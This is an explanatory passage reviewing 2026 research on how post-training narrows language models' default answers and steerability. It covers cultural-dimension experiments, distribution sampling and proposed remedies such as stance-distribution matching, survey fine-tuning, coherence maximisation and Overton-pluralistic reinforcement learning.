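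Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) test this defence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They distinguish two effects of training. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. Steerability loss means that requests for another perspective work less well or stop working. For example, an assistant that suggests meat recipes until the user says they are vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable.

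### Training a model towards one side

The study used about 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open, and deferring to a team leader or defending one's own view. The questions cover six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence. Both actions in each question are reasonable, so a model should be able to choose either one on request.

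Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They did this by SFT with three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), by DPO with GPT-4.1 mini, and by RLHF with Llama 3.1. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

In the default test, the model saw only the question and the two actions. In the steering test, the prompt also described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both principles when given them separately. In a third test, of recognition, the model had to say which action fitted a given principle better. The figures for Llama 3.1 are averages over the twelve runs:

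| Share of test questions | Before training | After SFT towards one side |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Followed both principles | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognised the right action for both principles | 76% | 11% |

The 50 per cent figure results from the design, since the runs towards opposite ends balance out. The effect was just as strong on work and family, which the training had not covered, so the models had learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

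Steerability fell much less when the models wrote their own answers. An AI judge rated these from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully adopts the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side that training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after it. A model that almost never picked the other action could still argue for it, though less fully. This suggests that some of the loss is a habit of picking one kind of option. The training included no requests for the other side, so the model was never penalised for ignoring them.

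In the DPO runs, default collapse was nearly complete at every setting of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with β = 2 and fell below 25 per cent with β = 0.05. The β = 2 result is the paper's best evidence for the defence, because it shows that training can fix a default firmly and still leave the alternative available.

For RLHF, the researchers also simulated disagreement among labelers by reversing some of the labels. Each training question had only one label, as did most of OpenAI's comparisons. With β = 0.001, the trained side became the default on 92 per cent of questions when the labels were unanimous, and on 93 per cent when a quarter of them were reversed. The reward models still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. They did so less consistently with a 55–45 split, and the trained side became the default on 70 per cent of questions.

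RLHF also reduced steerability, but these results are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, models lost steerability faster when the penalty was weaker. In written answers, the loss depended on how long the models were trained, and some models with a stronger penalty ended up the least steerable. Many of the RLHF models also gave most of their probability to outputs other than the two answer letters, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable.

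### Cannot or will not

A model that fails to follow a principle may be unable to identify which action the principle supports, or it may identify that action and still choose the other. The recognition test separates these cases. In the SFT runs, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, and only a small share looked like refusal.

On the recognition test, random guessing would get both principles right about 25 per cent of the time, but the trained models did so only 11 per cent of the time. They tended to name the trained action whichever principle they had read. This could reflect a loss of understanding or the same habit of picking one option, and their written answers suggest that habit is the more likely explanation.

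Dierking and colleagues took the twelve Llama models that SFT had made one-sided and trained them on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90 per cent of questions. A developer might therefore be able to restore a model's access to the alternatives while keeping the chosen default. However, the default weakened in two runs, to 74 per cent for competitiveness and 35 per cent for short-term thinking.

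The researchers warn that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt. They ran each setting only once. After the extra training, seven of the twelve models assigned less than a fifth of their probability to the two answer letters. The other five assigned them at least half, and steerability averaged 95 per cent in those models too.

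A second dataset, made up of survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree, complicates the theory that failed recognition causes the loss of steerability. Before training, the model could follow both groups on 46 per cent of these questions but passed the recognition test on only 13 per cent. One-sided SFT lowered steerability to 31 per cent but raised recognition to 33 per cent. So a model can often follow a group without passing the recognition test, and can become less steerable while getting better at recognition. Training on recognition still raised both figures to about 65 per cent, so the evidence for this remedy is stronger than the evidence for the theory.

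### Evidence from released models

Dierking and colleagues say that their one-sided training is "not meant to characterize deployed LLMs", whose developers combine many objectives and values. This difference probably matters a great deal, because a commercial assistant also trains on requests to write in character, argue a brief or follow a customer's instructions, and each of these rewards it for working out what the user wants. The experiment shows the effect one-sided training can have when no other objective counteracts it.

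Real models show signs of a milder loss. Dierking and colleagues cite later work by Sorensen and others, which found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express particular values at particular strengths. The models responded more readily in some directions than in others, and when a prompt combined several values, a strong one tended to dominate. But steering worked to a useful extent. Giving Phi-4 a profile of a religious group's values raised its accuracy in predicting that group's survey answers from 44.5 to 57.4 per cent.

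### Models adapted to countries

If asking a model to express a group's views is not enough, a developer could train a separate model for each group. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this purpose from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

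The researchers then used DPO to adapt Llama 3.1 separately to India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the adapted models on 900 dilemmas. An AI judge scored the answers on nine cultural traits, and the researchers compared these scores with those of real managers in each country. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. People in India and Japan also found the adapted models' answers more typical of their country, but the result for Brazil was inconclusive.

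Each model moved towards its own country, but the five models stayed close together. The average distance between two countries' real profiles was 0.494 points on a seven-point scale, while the average between two adapted models was 0.089, so the models kept about 18 per cent of the variation between countries. With SFT on the preferred replies, they kept 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two.

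The comparisons had kept most of the differences. A simple program could identify a respondent's country from the replies they preferred 78 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent from the original survey answers and 20 per cent by chance. Much of the compression therefore seems to come from training. SFT kept more of the differences than DPO after the same number of passes, but the gap was only five points, and the 30 per cent also reflects a second pass. Some of the compression may come from the measurement, because an AI judge's rating of a written answer differs from a manager's questionnaire score.

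### Describing a division of opinion without reproducing it

A model may be able to describe how opinion divides even if its own answers don't show it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70 and 30.

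The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For example, if the target is 70% A, always answering A has an error of 0.3. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 for separate answers and 0.03 for descriptions.

Adding randomness when the model picks an answer would not fix this. A model gives each possible answer a raw score and, as with reward scores, a 70–30 split between two answers requires a gap of 0.85. On some tasks, GPT-4o's first choice led by more than 14. The "temperature" setting divides this gap, so reducing 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

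Tests on real opinions are more informative than tests where the prompt states the split, because describing a split that has just been given is easy. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions and had it answer each as 100 imaginary Americans, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they repeated some of these prompts 50 times, 57 per cent of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Each description fits many real people, who would disagree with each other, though any one of them might well be that consistent. The error against the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the distribution of answers directly, without imaginary people.

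Post-training appears to cause much of the problem. In OLMo 2, an open model with a published copy from each training stage, the error on stated distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training on ordinary text and code did not cause similar damage in another model. Each stage builds on the previous one, so the figures don't show how much harm each would do alone.

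This mostly suits a restaurant chain choosing a new dish, because asking the model directly about customers' tastes gets the better answer. Verbalized sampling relies on the same ability. A researcher who needs one simulated reply per person can vary the order of the options and the wording of the question, which reduced the error to 0.36. Neither method changes the answer someone gets by just asking the model for its view.

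### Four proposed cures

Developers could also change the training, or give the model better examples of a group's views. Four recent proposals serve different kinds of pluralism:

| Method | Kind of pluralism | Who sets the target | What it does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance-distribution matching | Distributional | The developer | Balance on any single question |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Distributional | The people surveyed | Open-ended answers |
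| Coherence maximisation | Steerable | Nobody directly; it relies on patterns in training text | Users who name no group |
| Reinforcement learning for several views | Overton | Whoever compiles the reference views | How many people hold each view |

**Stance-distribution matching.** Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

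Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each view, q is the share the developer wants, and λ sets how heavily the model is penalised for missing that target. In the drinks example with an even reference model, a 70–30 split among labelers and β = 0.1, a model trained with ordinary RLHF suggests tea 0.02 per cent of the time. With a target of 70–30 and λ = 0.1, tea's share rises to only about 1 per cent. With λ = 0.9 it rises to 17 per cent, and it stays at about 14 per cent even if β then falls to almost zero. The target can therefore keep a minority view from disappearing, but only if the developer gives it a lot of weight.

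The new penalty depends on which views the model expresses, not on how it words them. This avoids a weakness of preference-matching regularisation, which gives a view more probability if the model has more ways of phrasing it. Within each view, the best policy still favours the answers that ordinary RLHF would favour.

In practice, one AI judge selects the requests relevant to the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale. To save computation, the method compares the target with the pooled answers to all these requests. A model could therefore favour hierarchy in every answer about work and equality in every answer about family, and still meet a 50–50 target.

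The researchers tried the method twice on a Llama 3 model, each time rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the model's default probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, a proportionally smaller improvement, because the two goals partly conflicted. The same judge guided training and measured the results. The researchers did not establish that the method preserves steerability.

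**Fine-tuning on survey answers.** SFT made Dierking and colleagues' models one-sided because every example took the same side. If 70 of 100 examples choose coffee and the model gives coffee a probability of q, the average training loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so a model that learns the data well will reproduce the split.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this on four small models with answers from three large social surveys. It measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If 70 per cent of people say "coffee" and the rest all say "tea", two people's answers match 58 per cent of the time. A model that always says "coffee" gives matching answers every time, so its ratio to the human rate is 1.7. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on more than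 roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human rate on all three surveys.

Too little data could make things worse. One model that started near the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 early in training before it recovered. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a model's majority answer matches the human one, since 70 per cent for tea would score the same as 70 per cent for coffee. All the survey questions were multiple-choice, so a model could reproduce the split in a poll and still give everyone the same advice in conversation.

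**Coherence maximisation.** Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, look for better examples to put in the prompt, without retraining the model. To get a model to answer as people in Turkey would, for example, a program gives random answers to a set of survey questions. It then changes the answers one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make each answer easier for a base model to predict from the others. The finished set goes into the prompt of a chat model, which then answers new questions as people in Turkey would.

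These machine-made examples worked about as well as real survey answers. The chat model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time with machine-made examples and 71.2 per cent with real answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. Examples that were equally accurate but fitted together less well did about eight points worse for both countries and political groups. For countries, they worked no better than naming the country alone.

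The method did little for groups whose views are harder to infer. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and made results for Brazil worse. Four survey answers from Nigeria, on questions where the program was least certain, raised accuracy there by more than 30 points to 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when the four questions were chosen at random. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that patterns in text are only a proxy for what people value, and may misrepresent places with little presence online.

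In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for covering many perspectives in one answer. The model lists the perspectives and then summarises them. A program matches each perspective with at most one entry on a reference list, so restating a view earns no extra credit. The reward rises with the share of the list covered and with how distinct the perspectives are, and correct formatting adds a small amount.

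A small Qwen model had an average coverage score of 16.6 with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without being asked for them. The trained model also beat an open OpenAI model with more than six times as many parameters. But the reference lists come from a dataset of machine-written views that people reviewed, and training does not reward the model for including a view missing from those lists. A view held by 2 per cent of the public also counts as much as one held by 60 per cent, which can produce the false balance that Overton pluralism is supposed to avoid.

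### Stereotypes and users who never ask

When a model speaks for a group, minority views within that group can be lost. Mahbub and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is the most common one in the country or party, so a model with a perfect score would give the most common answer every time. Preference collapse would then occur within each group rather than across the whole population. Making the examples predict one another may add to the problem, because real people often combine views that don't usually go together. The method failed for some groups, including independents, whose views follow no party line.

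Agarwal and colleagues aim to match a country's average, but they acknowledge that a model which assumes every user is average risks stereotyping. They also say that a model which ignores national differences flattens them. One of their evaluators contrasted an answer that emphasised harmony with a personal preference for individual expression. Fine-tuning on survey answers keeps the variation within a group, but it doesn't identify which of those views the user holds.

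Faithful representation can also conflict with other standards. For respondents who said that men should have more right to a job than women, Agarwal and colleagues' dataset contains replies that defend this view. The researchers leave it to others to decide how a model should handle such views. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards would exclude some of them, but the model would then represent the country less accurately.

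Steerability doesn't help users who never ask for another view, including those who don't know that one exists. Dierking and colleagues note that most deployed models have to work out which principle applies without being told. Naming a country had a small effect in PLURAL, which suggests that a passing remark about where a user lives may change little. Fu and colleagues' method helps these users most, because each answer contains several views. Stance-distribution matching also changes the default answers, but any one user may still see only one side.

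### Missing context and old surveys

Survey-based remedies also have the problem of missing context. In one example from PLURAL, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply is a firm no, based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. A language model invented the factory and the accidents, and nobody asked the woman whether these details would change her mind. The researchers checked 50 such comparisons and judged 98 per cent of them faithful to the survey, but this check cannot show what the respondents would have said about the invented situations.

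The views used as training targets also go out of date. Fu and colleagues define the range of acceptable views as something that shifts over time, yet they train on a fixed list. One of the surveys used for fine-tuning, the General Social Survey, contains answers from 1972 to 2024. If the prompt describes people by age, sex and education but doesn't give the year, the model learns a blend of several decades of opinion. American views on subjects such as same-sex relationships have changed so much that the blend may not match any year. Using only recent answers would help, but it would leave fewer examples for each group, and it was small datasets that sometimes made a model less varied.
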